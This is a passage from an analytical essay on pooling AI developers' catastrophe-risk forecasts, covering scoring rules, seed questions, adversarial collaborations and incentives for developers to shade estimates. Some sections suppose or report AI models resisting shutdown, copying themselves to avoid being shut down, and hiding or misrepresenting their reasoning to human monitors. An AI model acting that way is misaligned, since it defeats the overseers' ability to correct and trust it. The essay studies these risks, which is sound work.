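In a small panel, weighting could change the result greatly by chance. The imaginary Developers A, B and C estimated the risk at 1%, 5% and 20%, and their weights were 92.8%, 7.2% and almost nothing. Assigning those weights at random could produce a pooled forecast from 1.3% to about 19%, depending mostly on who got the largest weight. The average over all six arrangements is 8.7%, the same as with equal weights. Unless the scores contain real information about catastrophe, performance weighting would just add noise to the plain average.

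### How noise hides a real relationship

The tournament could also have missed a real correlation. A forecaster's score on 38 questions is partly luck, and luck weakens any relationship between the score and something else. Statisticians call this attenuation:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the scores × reliability of the estimates)

Reliability is the share of the differences between people's scores that reflects something stable about them. It ranges from 0, when the differences are all noise, to 1, when the scores contain no noise.

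Mellers and colleagues used this formula to correct their laboratory results. They divided the correlations of 0.46 and 0.60 by the square root of the reliability of their combined score, which raised the correlations to 0.73 and 0.84. The implied reliabilities are only about 0.4 and 0.5, even though the tasks were standardised and everyone in a survey did them in the same order.

The same formula shows that the tournament might have missed a real correlation between skill and estimated risk. Suppose the true correlation is −0.3, so that better forecasters tend to give lower risk estimates. If the accuracy scores have a reliability of 0.3 and the risk estimates 0.7, the expected observed correlation is −0.3 × √0.21, or about −0.14. With 169 participants, a correlation has to reach about 0.15 in either direction to be significant at the 5% level, so the researchers would miss this relationship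 more often than not.

Both reliabilities are guesses, and the one for risk estimates could be too high. In a survey of the public linked to the tournament, estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower when the question asked for odds, such as "1 in 1,000", instead of a percentage. One of the institute's employees thought that tournament participants were probably less affected, because many experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to probabilities, but nobody had tested this. If wording moved participants' answers even a hundredth as much, their estimates would be far less stable than the example assumes.

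Correcting for noise can't justify weighting, however. Under the example's assumptions, an observed correlation of zero is compatible with a true correlation of up to about 0.33 in either direction, so more skilled forecasters could tend to give either higher or lower estimates. Even a true correlation of −0.3 would imply a shift that is small compared with the disagreements among people in the AI industry. If people's estimates typically differ from the average by a factor of ten, a forecaster one standard deviation more skilled than average would tend to give an estimate half the average.

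### Habits that could help or mislead

The best argument for some carry-over is that good forecasters have habits that seem useful for almost any question. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* quotes the project's researchers, who found that the best forecasters were more open-minded and spent more time deliberating and updating their forecasts. Good forecasters also tend to start from base rates (how often similar things have happened) and to notice that an event is more likely over 25 years than over five. Atanasov (2023) reviews a decade of research on finding skilled forecasters and considers individual skill valuable for making a crowd more accurate.

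Base rates are harder to apply to an AI catastrophe because they depend on which past events count as similar. A forecaster who looks at how often a new technology has wiped out humanity will start from zero, while one who looks at what happened when a more capable species or society met a less capable one will start much higher. A forecaster's record on questions about elections or benchmarks doesn't show how well they choose between such comparisons.

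*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that specialists and superforecasters spent four months trying to persuade each other, with incentives to share their best arguments, but neither group materially changed the other's views. They may have learned little because they already knew the arguments. But superforecasters, whose main strength is changing their minds at the right time, showed little sign of doing so on the question that most divided the two groups.

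Some habits that help with near-term questions may do harm on long-term ones. Sempere (2023), in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, gives the example of assuming that things will change more slowly than people think, which is good advice for the next few months but could be bad for the next few decades. Forecasters also learn from feedback, and they won't get any on questions about 2050 until then.

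AI may be the subject where this habit has hurt skilled forecasters' accuracy the most so far. Alexander calls the field "a forecasting anomaly", because top human and AI forecasters have underestimated progress every year. In the summer of 2026 they gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem that year, and it solved one in September. That miss alone proves little, because an event with a 5% chance should happen one time in 20. Repeated underestimates are stronger evidence of a problem, though some of the experts Alexander spoke to do not think there is one.

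This also complicates the tournament's result, because the institute measured accuracy over all 38 questions. The experts did better on the four about AI and also gave higher estimates of AI risk, so an analyst who used only those four as seeds would probably have given more weight to the higher estimates. Those four questions are a weak basis for doing so, because they all resolved in favour of fast progress. Anyone who expected AI to advance quickly would have scored well on them, including people who expect it to go well.

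Participants' estimates for AI were also highly correlated with their estimates for engineered diseases and nuclear war. Knowing more about AI would not explain why someone worries more about nuclear weapons, so part of the disagreement probably comes from different general views of how dangerous the world is.

The tournament's next large set of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. The institute plans to compare participants' accuracy on questions that resolved by 2024 with their accuracy on those for 2030 and 2050. This would show directly whether short-run skill lasts over longer periods, which comparing short-run accuracy with risk estimates cannot do.

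### AI forecasters on unusual questions

The same doubts apply to AI forecasters, such as the evaluators in Abaluck's tripwire. Alexander writes that AI forecasters now match or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, but that it is still an open question how much worse they do on other kinds.

Conditional questions, which the tripwire depends on, are the best-studied example. The Forecasting Research Institute tested AI forecasters on them around late 2025 and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary questions, apparently because the AI forecasters didn't fully understand the concept. The experts Alexander interviewed expected gradual improvement. In November 2026 they thought AI was still worse at conditional questions than top superforecasters, and would not guess whether it was better than an average smart person. The institute is working on a benchmark that should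 give a clearer answer.

A regulator would need to forecast the effects of its decision, which is harder still. Suppose regulators pause development only when they see signs of danger. Disasters might then be more common after pauses than at other times, even if every pause made the world safer. A correct conditional forecast would give a high risk after a pause, and a regulator who mistook this for the effect of pausing would wrongly decide not to pause.

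AI forecasters could try to separate the two by considering many combinations of circumstances and changing only the decision in each. Ten yes-or-no circumstances give 1,024 combinations, far too many for a human panel but manageable for a machine. At least one company already does something like this, but nobody has studied how well it works.

The real world can't be rerun, so researchers at the institute are using Freeciv, a free version of the strategy game *Civilization*. They can load a saved game, change one decision and play on many times to see how often each outcome follows. They can then compare an AI's forecasts with the true effect of the decision. Alexander acknowledges that the real world is harder to forecast than a game, but hopes that the gap between ordinary and causal forecasting will be similar in both. If it is, the game could show how much of an AI's skill at ordinary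 forecasting carries over to questions about causes. It would not show whether the AI understands AI catastrophe, because the rules of AI development, unlike those of the game, are unknown.

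## Can near-term outcomes test an estimate of a rare catastrophe?

The classical model scores ranges for quantities, but a catastrophe estimate is one probability for one event. To test the estimate itself, an analyst has to score probabilities, and do so while the event has not happened.

### Scoring a probability

The simplest check groups forecasts by their stated probability. For example, an analyst can collect every event to which a developer gave about a 2% chance and count how many happened. If the forecasts are sound, about two in 100 should happen. Seeing none would be only weak evidence against the developer, because sound forecasts would still give that result 13% of the time. The chance of seeing none falls below 5% only with at least 149 independent events.

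Scoring rules grade each forecast separately. The Brier score, as before, is the squared error of the stated probability. The logarithmic score, written here as a penalty, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Lower is better on both, but they differ greatly for probabilities near 0% or 100%. A forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens gets the worst possible Brier score, 1, but an infinite logarithmic penalty.

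### 2% a year or 0.1% a year

Suppose one developer puts the yearly chance of a catastrophe at 2% and another puts it at 0.1%. Over ten years, these come to about 18% and 1%, a disagreement about as large as some in the industry.

| | 2% forecast | 0.1% forecast | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score, quiet year | 0.0004 | 0.000001 | 0.0004 |
| Brier score, year with a catastrophe | 0.960 | 0.998 | 0.038 |
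| Logarithmic penalty, quiet year | 0.020 | 0.001 | 0.019 |
| Logarithmic penalty, year with a catastrophe | 3.9 | 6.9 | 3.0 |

Differences in the logarithmic penalty translate directly into odds. Each quiet year multiplies the odds in favour of the lower estimate by 0.999/0.98, or about 1.019. To reach odds of 20 to 1 from even odds, the analyst needs

ln 20 / ln(0.999/0.98) ≈ 156 quiet years

A single catastrophe would multiply the odds by 20 in the other direction and cancel all 156 years.

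If the yearly risk is 2%, there is a 90% chance of no catastrophe in five years. In that case the developer that was right has the worse score on both rules, because the lowest estimate scores best when nothing happens. There is an even chance that this developer will still be behind after 34 years. Sempere makes the same point about pandemics. If the yearly risk is 2%, a pandemic arrives every 50 years on average, and until then the people who said roughly zero have the better record. If the world still exists at the end of 2030, Huang's estimate of zero will have earned a perfect score, whatever the risk really was.

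The scoring rules keep the lead in proportion to the evidence. Five years without a catastrophe move the odds from even to 1.1 to 1, which would justify shifting the weights from 50/50 to about 52/48. The harm comes when an analyst ranks the developers and treats a trivial lead as decisive. Asking more often adds no evidence, since 12 months without a catastrophe are the same as one year without one. For extinction, the record can only ever contain years in which it did not happen, because nobody would be left to score the forecasts if it did.

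### Testing the theory behind the number

Near-term outcomes may be more useful for testing the theory behind an estimate. If two theories of AI risk disagree about something that will happen soon, the outcome is evidence for one of them, however good or bad their supporters are at forecasting. Bayes' rule gives the size of the change:

odds after = odds before × P(outcome if theory 1 is true) / P(outcome if theory 2 is true)

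Suppose one of two theories is true. Under the first, AI systems resist control more as they become more capable, and the chance of catastrophe is 30%. Under the second, ordinary engineering keeps them in check, and the chance is 0.5%. Developer D gives the first theory a 30% chance of being true, so its catastrophe estimate is 0.3 × 30% + 0.7 × 0.5%, or about 9.4%. Developer E gives the first theory a 1% chance, so its estimate is about 0.8%. Both developers agree that resistance has a 60% chance of increasing in next year's shutdown tests if the first theory is true, and a 20% chance if the second is.

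| | D's estimate | E's estimate | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 9.4% | 0.8% | 8.6 |
| If resistance increases | 17.1% | 1.4% | 15.7 |
| If it does not | 5.7% | 0.6% | 5.1 |

An increase would lead both developers to triple their odds on the first theory, but the gap between their estimates would nearly double. The gap would narrow only if the tests went well, and then mainly because D would lower its estimate.

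If forecasters update consistently, their possible later estimates, weighted by their chances, must average out to their current estimate. In the table, D thinks there is a 32% chance that resistance will increase, and the weighted average of its two possible later estimates is the 9.4% it gives today. A forecaster who now says 0.1% can therefore expect at most a 10% chance of later being at 1% or higher. People with very low estimates have to expect that near-term evidence will hardly change them.

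Seed questions chosen for this purpose would differ from those chosen to measure skill. If both theories predict the same benchmark scores, the likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule is 1, so the scores can't favor either theory.

### Searching for informative questions

The Forecasting Research Institute has looked for questions on which the theories do disagree. For *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed three superforecasters and 21 experts on AI and existential risk. They asked what would noticeably change each person's probability that AI will cause human extinction (a population below 5,000) by 2100. Each interview produced a tree of possible events, with the person's estimate changing at every branch. The researchers turned these events into 75 precise questions.

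Eight superforecasters then rated the questions by their value of information, which is how much learning the answer would change a person's estimate on average, weighting each possible answer by its likelihood. A question about an alarming event that almost certainly won't happen has a low value. The researchers express each value as a share of the maximum, the value of learning for certain whether AI will cause extinction.

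The most informative question, whether AI would cause deaths on a large scale and meet with an ineffectual response by 2050, scored 6.3% of the maximum. The second, at 3.6%, was whether AI systems would take basic freedoms from many people by 2030, for example by freezing the assets of at least 1% of a country's population for over a year. The best of the popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms scored 0.28%. Among questions that resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones.

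Searching carefully for questions therefore helps a great deal, but even the best one leaves most of the uncertainty unresolved. The ratings also came from only eight people, all fairly sceptical of AI risk, who were predicting how their own views would change. McCaslin and colleagues suggest checking from 2030 whether forecasters update as they said they would. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) has opened the extinction question and four of the indicators to public forecasts.

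### Eight weeks of looking for a decisive question

In April and May 2023, the institute also brought together people who disagreed about AI risk and asked them to find the questions that would settle their argument. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the project. The participants were 11 "concerned" experts and 11 "sceptics", nine of whom were superforecasters. They disagreed about how likely AI was to cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity does not recover. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31.

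The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because of the attention AI risk had received from politicians and the public since the release of GPT-4, so the discussions did not cause all of the fall. Misunderstanding does not seem to explain the remaining gap, because each side could summarise the other's arguments well.

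One of the best questions for bringing the groups together was whether METR or a similar organisation would conclude by the end of 2030 that the most advanced AI models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down outside the laboratory. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate its effect with a typical pair, to whom they give the names Blake and Yael:

| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap in percentage points |
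|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that evaluators find these abilities | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Catastrophe estimate today | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| If evaluators find them | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| If they do not | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

The researchers combine the pair's forecasts into a 22% chance that evaluators will find these abilities. Weighting the two possible gaps by that probability gives an expected gap of about 21.7 points, roughly 5% smaller than today's, though their report gives 21.48 points, or 5.35%. As with Developers D and E, Blake and Yael would not converge on a middle estimate, and they would move apart if the evidence were alarming.

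Questions that look important often had no value for the median person in either group. These included whether US economic growth would average at least 4% a year until 2030 and whether the government would require testing before AI systems are released. A question about mathematics had little more value. The sceptics gave a 20% chance that AI would solve novel mathematical problems by 2030, and the concerned group gave 10%. If the results of 2026 meet the question's terms, the sceptics forecast this question better. But both groups had said in advance that this outcome would barely affect their estimates. It is therefore evidence about their skill at forecasting mathematics, but almost no evidence about catastrophe.

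Each group's most informative question was whether people it already trusted would change their minds. The sceptics' question was whether, by 2030, the median superforecaster would put the risk of extinction at 5% or more. The concerned group's was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would halve their estimates. If the researchers did, the median concerned participant's estimate would drop to 6%, while the median sceptic's would not change. An analyst could score forecasts on these questions, but the answers would be opinions about AI risk rather than measurements of it.

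The groups disagree less about the distant future. The median sceptic gave a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, a huge fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years, compared with 40% for the concerned group. The concerned group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics by 2450. If much of the dispute is about what happens between those dates, outcomes before 2030 can reveal only a little about it. *All forecasting is conditional forecasting* argues that people who disagree often divide up the world differently, which is another reason why a list of shared questions may fail to capture their disagreement.

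Most of the project's questions resolve in 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute leaves open how much people should then trust the 2100 estimates from whichever group did better.

### The olympiad forecasts

Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky have long disagreed about how suddenly AI will become powerful. In 2021 they looked for a near-term question they disagreed on, and chose whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022) lists their probabilities as 8% for Christiano and 16% for Yudkowsky. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025, and Christiano later conceded.

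Yudkowsky had given the outcome twice the probability that Christiano had, so it doubled the odds in Yudkowsky's favour, which is one "bit" of evidence. Without a gold medal, the odds would have moved in Christiano's favour by a factor of only 0.92/0.84, or about 1.1. Somebody who had considered Christiano's outlook four times as likely as Yudkowsky's should now consider it twice as likely, a fall from 80% to 67%, which is the largest change the result could justify.

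A win for Yudkowsky probably justifies a smaller update than Christiano first proposed. He suggested that anyone who had trusted the two equally should give Yudkowsky double weight after a win. One reader thought a factor of 1.05 more sensible, since neither man had studied the question for long, and Christiano moved the suggestion to a footnote. The size of the update also depended heavily on Christiano's exact forecast. In a comment on the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, he said he had started below 4% and raised his forecast after looking at past problems and medal thresholds. If he had stayed at 4%, the same medal would have counted for two bits instead of one.

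Christiano also said in advance that a gold medal would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%, and his probability of a very abrupt transition from 30% to 50%. Those are substantial changes, but they concern timing and speed. He thought the result would provide little evidence about his deeper disagreements with Yudkowsky, and the two had not managed to turn any of those disagreements into a question they would answer differently.

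Ten independent outcomes worth one bit each could together shift the odds a thousandfold. But most questions yield less evidence than the olympiad question did, because the surprising result usually doesn't happen. If 16% was the right probability, its expected yield was only about 0.05 bits in Yudkowsky's favour, and it would take nearly 90 independent questions like it to reach odds of 20 to 1.

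### Are these probabilities too unreliable to use?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think that governments should ignore such estimates. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argue that a legitimate state owes people a justification they could reasonably accept when it restricts their freedom. An insurer can justify a probability with data on similar drivers, but no past events resemble extinction by AI closely enough. An astronomer can justify one with a model, but nobody has such a model of how AI will develop and how governments will respond. That leaves personal judgement, and experts' judgements differ widely. In the 2022 tournament, the middle half of AI experts' estimates of extinction by 2100 ranged from 0.25% to 12%.

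Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good record cannot make these judgements credible, because exaggerating rare risks barely affects a forecaster's score. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. The first always reports it, and the second does the same but never goes below 1%. The first is the better forecaster, but they calculate that showing this would take about a hundred million forecasts from each with the logarithmic score, and about a trillion with the Brier score.

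Those numbers are so large partly because the two forecasters answer different questions, so luck on ordinary events hides the small difference on rare ones. If both answered the same questions, their scores would differ only on events with a true probability below 1%, and about a thousand of those events would be enough under either rule. If about 300 independent events all failed to happen, that would favor an estimate of one in a million over an estimate of 1% by 20 to 1. Exaggeration can therefore be detected in principle, and far more easily when forecasters answer the same questions. The argument still holds against any realistic scheme for scoring developers, which would have dozens of questions, few of them about rare events.

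Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that scoring rules push estimates up, because the logarithmic rule gives an infinite penalty for calling a real risk impossible. Suppose a forecaster thinks the true risk is equally likely to be 0.01%, 0.1%, 1% or 10%. A proper scoring rule rewards reporting the average, 2.8%, which depends almost entirely on the highest figure. They suggest the median might be closer to what people mean by a true belief. For a single event, however, the average is the right probability, and an insurer who based premiums on the median would expect to lose money.

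Their worry that forecasters are self-selected is harder to dismiss. People who think AI could change the world are more likely to go into AI research, and people who worry about extinction may be more likely to take up forecasting. Election forecasters who shared a bias would find out after a few elections, but people forecasting extinction will never get a result that exposes any bias they share.

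Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that would be worth having even if the risk were negligible, and they reject restrictions on AI development, which they expect to increase the risk. One reader asked how they could be confident of that if nobody can estimate the risk, and why policies should not also have to work if the risk is high. Narayanan and Kapoor place the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict freedom. That is a defensible political principle, but it decides the question without evidence about AI.

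Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, defends probabilities for unique events as useful for policy. Hickman, who worked at the forecasting platform Metaculus, argues that numbers complement scenarios and qualitative predictions, and that they make forecasters accountable because others can track who is consistently right about AI progress. This is convincing for AI progress, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept that skill at forecasting AI milestones is evidence of future skill at the same thing. But it doesn't answer their point about rare events. Doom Debates' *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024) accuses them of misunderstanding Bayesian probability. Narayanan and Kapoor say they have no objection in principle to giving unique events a probability, but they object that these particular probabilities have too little support.

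The objection applies less to a pact between developers than to a law. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that forecasts may help companies and other private decision-makers, who don't have to justify their decisions to the public as a government does. A company deciding whether to take an irreversible step also has to act on some view of the risk, even if it refuses to write down a number.

### Smaller incidents as precursors

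Asteroids show how small events can inform an estimate of a large one. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and know how frequency falls as size increases, so they can extrapolate to impacts that nobody has seen. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how large an impact it would take to ruin agriculture worldwide.

An analyst could try to estimate the chance of a catastrophe from smaller AI incidents. Suppose that over ten years 100 incidents each killed at least ten people, and that incidents ten times as deadly are ten times as rare. Extending this pattern to 800 million deaths, about a tenth of humanity, gives a chance of roughly one in 800,000 per decade. If incidents ten times as deadly are only about three times as rare, the chance is about 1%, nearly 9,000 times higher. Even 100 incidents would show only roughly how quickly incidents become rarer as they become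 deadlier, so plausible estimates would still differ by a factor of over 1,000.

A more basic problem is that the largest events may not belong on the curve. An asteroid ten times as large obeys the same physics, but a chatbot that gives fatal medical advice and a system that escapes human control may have little in common beyond being AI. Counting deaths from the first could therefore be almost useless for estimating the risk of the second. Precursors are more informative if they share the suspected mechanism. For example, a model that evades shutdown in real use without harming anyone would be better evidence about loss of control than a fatal accident caused by a faulty program.

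Even then, people may disagree about whether an incident raises or lowers the risk of catastrophe. Participants in the adversarial collaboration considered two separate events by 2030 in which AI kills large and increasing numbers of people. When they spent about ten minutes on the question, the median concerned participant's estimate of catastrophe was 37% if this happened and 23% if it did not. In a version that took about an hour, the figures were 17% and 23%, so the same kind of disaster lowered the estimate. Either response is reasonable, because deadly incidents would show that AI is dangerous but could also frighten governments into acting in time. The sceptics' estimates only rose, to 1.3% in the longer version, but they gave the events about a one in 400 chance of happening.

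The top question in *Conditional Trees* avoids some of this ambiguity because it asks about the deaths and the response together. Analysts who base seed questions on incidents could do the same by asking both how many people an incident will kill and whether the developer will withdraw the model within a month. The reporting rules in California and the EU may supply facts for such questions, but a record with few or no incidents would be hard to interpret, because it could mean that systems are safe or that the dangerous ones do not exist yet.

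### Scoring forecasts that never resolve

Reciprocal scoring rewards forecasters for how closely they predict what other skilled forecasters will say. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains that if several teams each expect the others to aim for accuracy, the most accurate answer is the natural one for all of them to choose. Because the scores don't depend on what really happens, the method can be used for questions about the year 2100 or the effects of a policy that no government adopts.

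Reciprocal scoring has worked on questions with known answers. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned some forecasters to this method and others to an ordinary proper scoring rule. The two groups were equally accurate, and both beat a control group. *Improving judgments of existential risk* recommends the method for threats to humanity, on the grounds that even a modest improvement in forecasts one to five years ahead could save a great many lives.

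The logic depends on two assumptions that Narayanan and Kapoor doubt in the case of AI. The first is that more effort brings forecasters closer to the truth, which requires that there be evidence to find. The second is that forecasters have no easier way to guess what the others will say. The medians from the 2022 tournament are public, so anyone in a later round can start from those and adjust them slightly. Estimates would then converge without anyone learning more about the risk.

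The second assumption fails among developers. Amodei's 25% and Musk's 20% are public, so a rival could predict them by reading the news. Reciprocal scoring could still be useful for a panel of outsiders who have access to the same confidential evidence and do not know one another's answers. It would reward them for studying that evidence, but it could not reveal an error they all shared.

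## Would developers answer honestly, and what safeguards would a scoring scheme need?

AI developers would be competing for influence over a decision about their own products, whereas experts on volcanoes or fish stocks usually have little to gain from their panel's answer. Developers also know and control things that other forecasters do not. A scoring scheme that doesn't account for these differences could do worse than an unweighted average of the estimates.

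### Honest seeds, shaded estimates

A developer could answer every seed question honestly, earn a large weight and then misstate its catastrophe estimate. The scores don't discourage this because they cover only the seed questions. In the earlier example, Developer A had 92.8% of the weight and put the risk at 1%. If A really believed the risk was 5%, its understatement would lower the pooled forecast from 5.0% to 1.3%. With equal weights, it would lower the forecast only from 10% to 8.7%. Weighting by record therefore nearly triples the effect of A's understatement.

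An analyst cannot directly detect whether a developer has shaded an estimate. Colson and Cooke cite O'Hagan and colleagues' observation that nobody can measure whether a stated judgement matches what the expert believes, because the only way to learn what the expert believes is to ask.

Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, studied forecasters who have a stake in the decision their forecast informs. In his example, a mayor will hold a ceremony in the park, or in a rented banquet hall if rain is likely. The weather forecaster is related to the hall's owner, so has a reason to exaggerate the chance of rain. Boutilier proposes offsetting this interest with a payment. If the booking is worth $100 to the forecaster, the mayor pays the forecaster an extra $100 whenever she chooses the park, on top of an ordinary reward for accuracy.

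The remedy requires the mayor to know what the booking is worth to the forecaster. If she knows this only roughly, she can limit the gain from lying but can't guarantee honesty. For an AI developer, the payment would have to match the profit from its next model, which could be billions of dollars. Even then, it would remove the reason to lie but wouldn't reward accuracy. The mayor can reward accuracy because she sees whether it rains, but a catastrophe estimate can't be tested this way.

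A regulator can't correct for dishonest answers by adjusting every estimate upwards, because developers' interests differ. The leading developer may want a low pooled forecast so that it can go ahead, while a developer that has fallen behind may want a high one that would stop the leader.

The best safeguard is to make developers break their estimates into steps, some of which others can check. Suppose a developer gives a 40% chance that its models will resist shutdown more often next year, and puts the risk of catastrophe at 8% if they do and 1% if they don't. That implies an overall risk of 3.8%. To get the total down to 1%, the developer would have to lower the 40%, which would hurt its score on a seed question, or lower the other two figures. If resistance does increase, the developer will already have put the risk at 8% in writing. But nobody can test the 8% or the 1%, so a determined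 developer could still understate them.

### When exaggeration wins

Proper scoring rules no longer guarantee honest answers when forecasters mainly want to beat their rivals. *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters* (Lichtendahl and Winkler, 2007) showed that a competitive forecaster typically does best by exaggerating probabilities towards 0% or 100%.

Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, describe a forecaster who thinks an event has an 80% chance of happening and whose rival says 90%. If she honestly says 80%, she gets the better score only if the event does not happen, which she thinks has a 20% chance. If she says 95% instead, she wins whenever the event happens, so her chance of winning rises to 80%.

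Forecasters can also gain by giving a different forecast from the others. Suppose three people forecast a number that is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 100, and the closest forecast wins. If all three say 50, each has a one-in-three chance of winning. If one says 49 instead, that person wins almost half the time.

People do this in practice. In 2017 Andrew Landgraf won a contest on the data science site Kaggle to forecast US college basketball games. He modelled both the games and his competitors' likely entries, then searched for the entry with the best chance of finishing in the top five.

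The classical model comes close to such a contest, because its optimised cut-off often gives one expert all the weight. Even without a cut-off, dividing each expert's score by the total can reward dishonesty. Witkowski and colleagues show this with an ordinary proper score. A forecaster thinks an event has a 50% chance and expects her only rival to say 100%. If the event does not happen, the rival scores zero and she gets the whole share, so her forecast affects her share only if the event happens. By saying 80% instead of 50%, she raises her expected share from 71% to 74%.

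Exaggeration also distorts the record. Lichtendahl and Winkler note that it can make well-calibrated forecasters look overconfident, so an analyst would be scoring their tactics as well as their judgement. However, Witkowski and colleagues cite a later paper by Lichtendahl and others in which, under certain assumptions, a plain average of exaggerated forecasts is more accurate than a plain average of honest ones. This supports using a plain average rather than performance weights, which depend on an honest record.

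Sealed forecasts are a partial safeguard. Developers would submit their answers by the same deadline, and nobody would see any of them until all were in. This prevents copying and stops a developer from seeing a rival's high catastrophe estimate and lowering its own to cancel it out. Sealing would not have stopped Landgraf, who predicted what his competitors would submit. Developers could also predict their rivals' answers from earlier answers and public statements.

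Changing the formula works better. Kilgour and Gerchak (2004), in *Elicitation of Probabilities Using Competitive Scoring Rules*, pay each forecaster according to the difference between their own result and the others' average. Witkowski and colleagues use this idea to set each forecaster's chance of winning a prize:

share_i = 1/n + (1/n) × (score_i − average score of the others)

Here n is the number of forecasters and scores run from 0 to 1. A forecaster's answers affect this share only through their own score, so honesty maximises the expected share. Witkowski and colleagues need a lottery because there is only one prize, and they prove that no contest without randomness can always make honesty strictly the best policy. But influence over a forecast can be divided, so an analyst could use the shares directly as weights.

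Suppose A, B and C score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 on a set of seeds. Their weights would be 40%, 35% and 25%, and the pooled forecast would be about 7.2%. As this example shows, the formula's main drawback is that it hardly distinguishes good forecasters from bad ones. With n developers, no weight can exceed 2/n, or 67% when there are three. The formula also needs a score with fixed limits, which rules out the logarithmic score, which best separates a risk of 0.1% from one of 1%.

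### Developers control some of the answers

Developers decide when to release a model, which results to publish and how to classify the risks, so they can influence the outcomes of some questions they are scored on. A developer that predicts it will withhold two models can make the forecast come true by withholding two. A developer that predicts few safety incidents has a reason to investigate fewer of them, and if it did, the scoring scheme would have made AI less safe.

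Developers can influence benchmark scores too. According to Epoch AI, many companies tune their models specifically for SWE-Bench Verified, the test of software problems, and some people's job is to raise the score. A developer that had forecast a high score on a benchmark could assign more people to it to help the forecast come true.

Four of the 12 sample seeds listed earlier rely on developers' own reports: the training speed-up and the numbers of higher risk tiers, withheld models and critical incidents. Anthropic's model cards and risk reports run to hundreds of pages, but Amodei acknowledged in a September 2026 essay that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

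The most important safeguard is to have outsiders settle the questions. They should run the tests themselves and apply risk tiers they defined in advance. The analyst can also exclude from each developer's score any question that depends mainly on that developer's own decisions. OpenAI would then earn points for forecasting Anthropic's risk tiers but not its own. This leaves fewer seed questions, and a different set for each developer, which makes their scores harder to compare.

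Even with outside judges, a company could improve its score by moving a launch from December to January. Companies delay launches for many legitimate reasons, so nobody could prove that the score was the motive. Counting every model that has finished training by the deadline, released or not, would prevent this, but only if outsiders can see what a company has trained.

The target question has a similar problem. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes the risk as something that developers and governments can change, not a fixed chance like a roll of the dice. A developer that says 1% may mean it intends to be careful. The question should therefore describe a specific plan, such as a particular training run with named precautions, so that every developer estimates the risk of the same actions.

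### Inside knowledge

The public often has not seen AI companies' best models. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both have models far more powerful than any they have released. Her account draws on more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates.

Suppose the best public score on a test is 55, but one developer has an unreleased model that scores 78. That developer might give quantiles of 78, 82 and 90 for next year, while its rivals give 50, 60 and 75. If the answer is 83, the developer with the unreleased model looks far better calibrated, although it may only have relied on its own test results. The leading developer would have this kind of advantage on all five sample seeds that depend mainly on how capable models become.

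Some people evidently think such information is worth money. Gizmodo reported that OpenAI fired an employee for using confidential company information on prediction markets such as Polymarket, where people bet on future events.

Inside knowledge is also relevant to the target question. Mills's sources say that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version of it for human monitors. A developer that has seen this knows something important about the risk. But giving that developer's estimate a high weight is a poor way to use the knowledge, because the other members of a pact would have to trust the number without seeing the evidence behind it.

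A better method is to give independent forecasters the same confidential evidence and compare their scores with the developer's. If the developer scores 0.90 and those forecasters score 0.88, nearly all of the developer's lead over the public came from access to that evidence. Longer-range questions also help, since a company knows little about models it has not begun to train.

The comparison requires companies to show outsiders their most valuable secrets, and those outsiders may still miss things staff learned from months of working with a model. A developer can also lose its advantage in access. One that led in 2027 and earned a high score could be behind by 2028, when the others come to rely on its estimate.

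### Who speaks for a developer?

Mills found sharp disagreement inside the companies. Some insiders think researchers can work out how to control the most advanced models, while others want companies to stop training new ones. Employees at several frontier companies felt that their executives no longer understood how serious the risks were.

Who answers for a company could matter as much as the weights. If A's chief executive says 1% and its safety team says 10%, the pooled forecast is 1.3% using the chief executive's estimate and 9.6% using the safety team's. A company could also have its best forecasters answer the seed questions and its chief executive supply the catastrophe estimate.

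Each of the obvious candidates has drawbacks. A chief executive can commit the company but has the most to lose from a pause. Safety researchers know the evidence on loss of control, but people who worry about AI are more likely to choose that work. A staff poll covers more views, but many employees know little about the subject or own shares in the company. Those who feel strongly may also be the most likely to respond.

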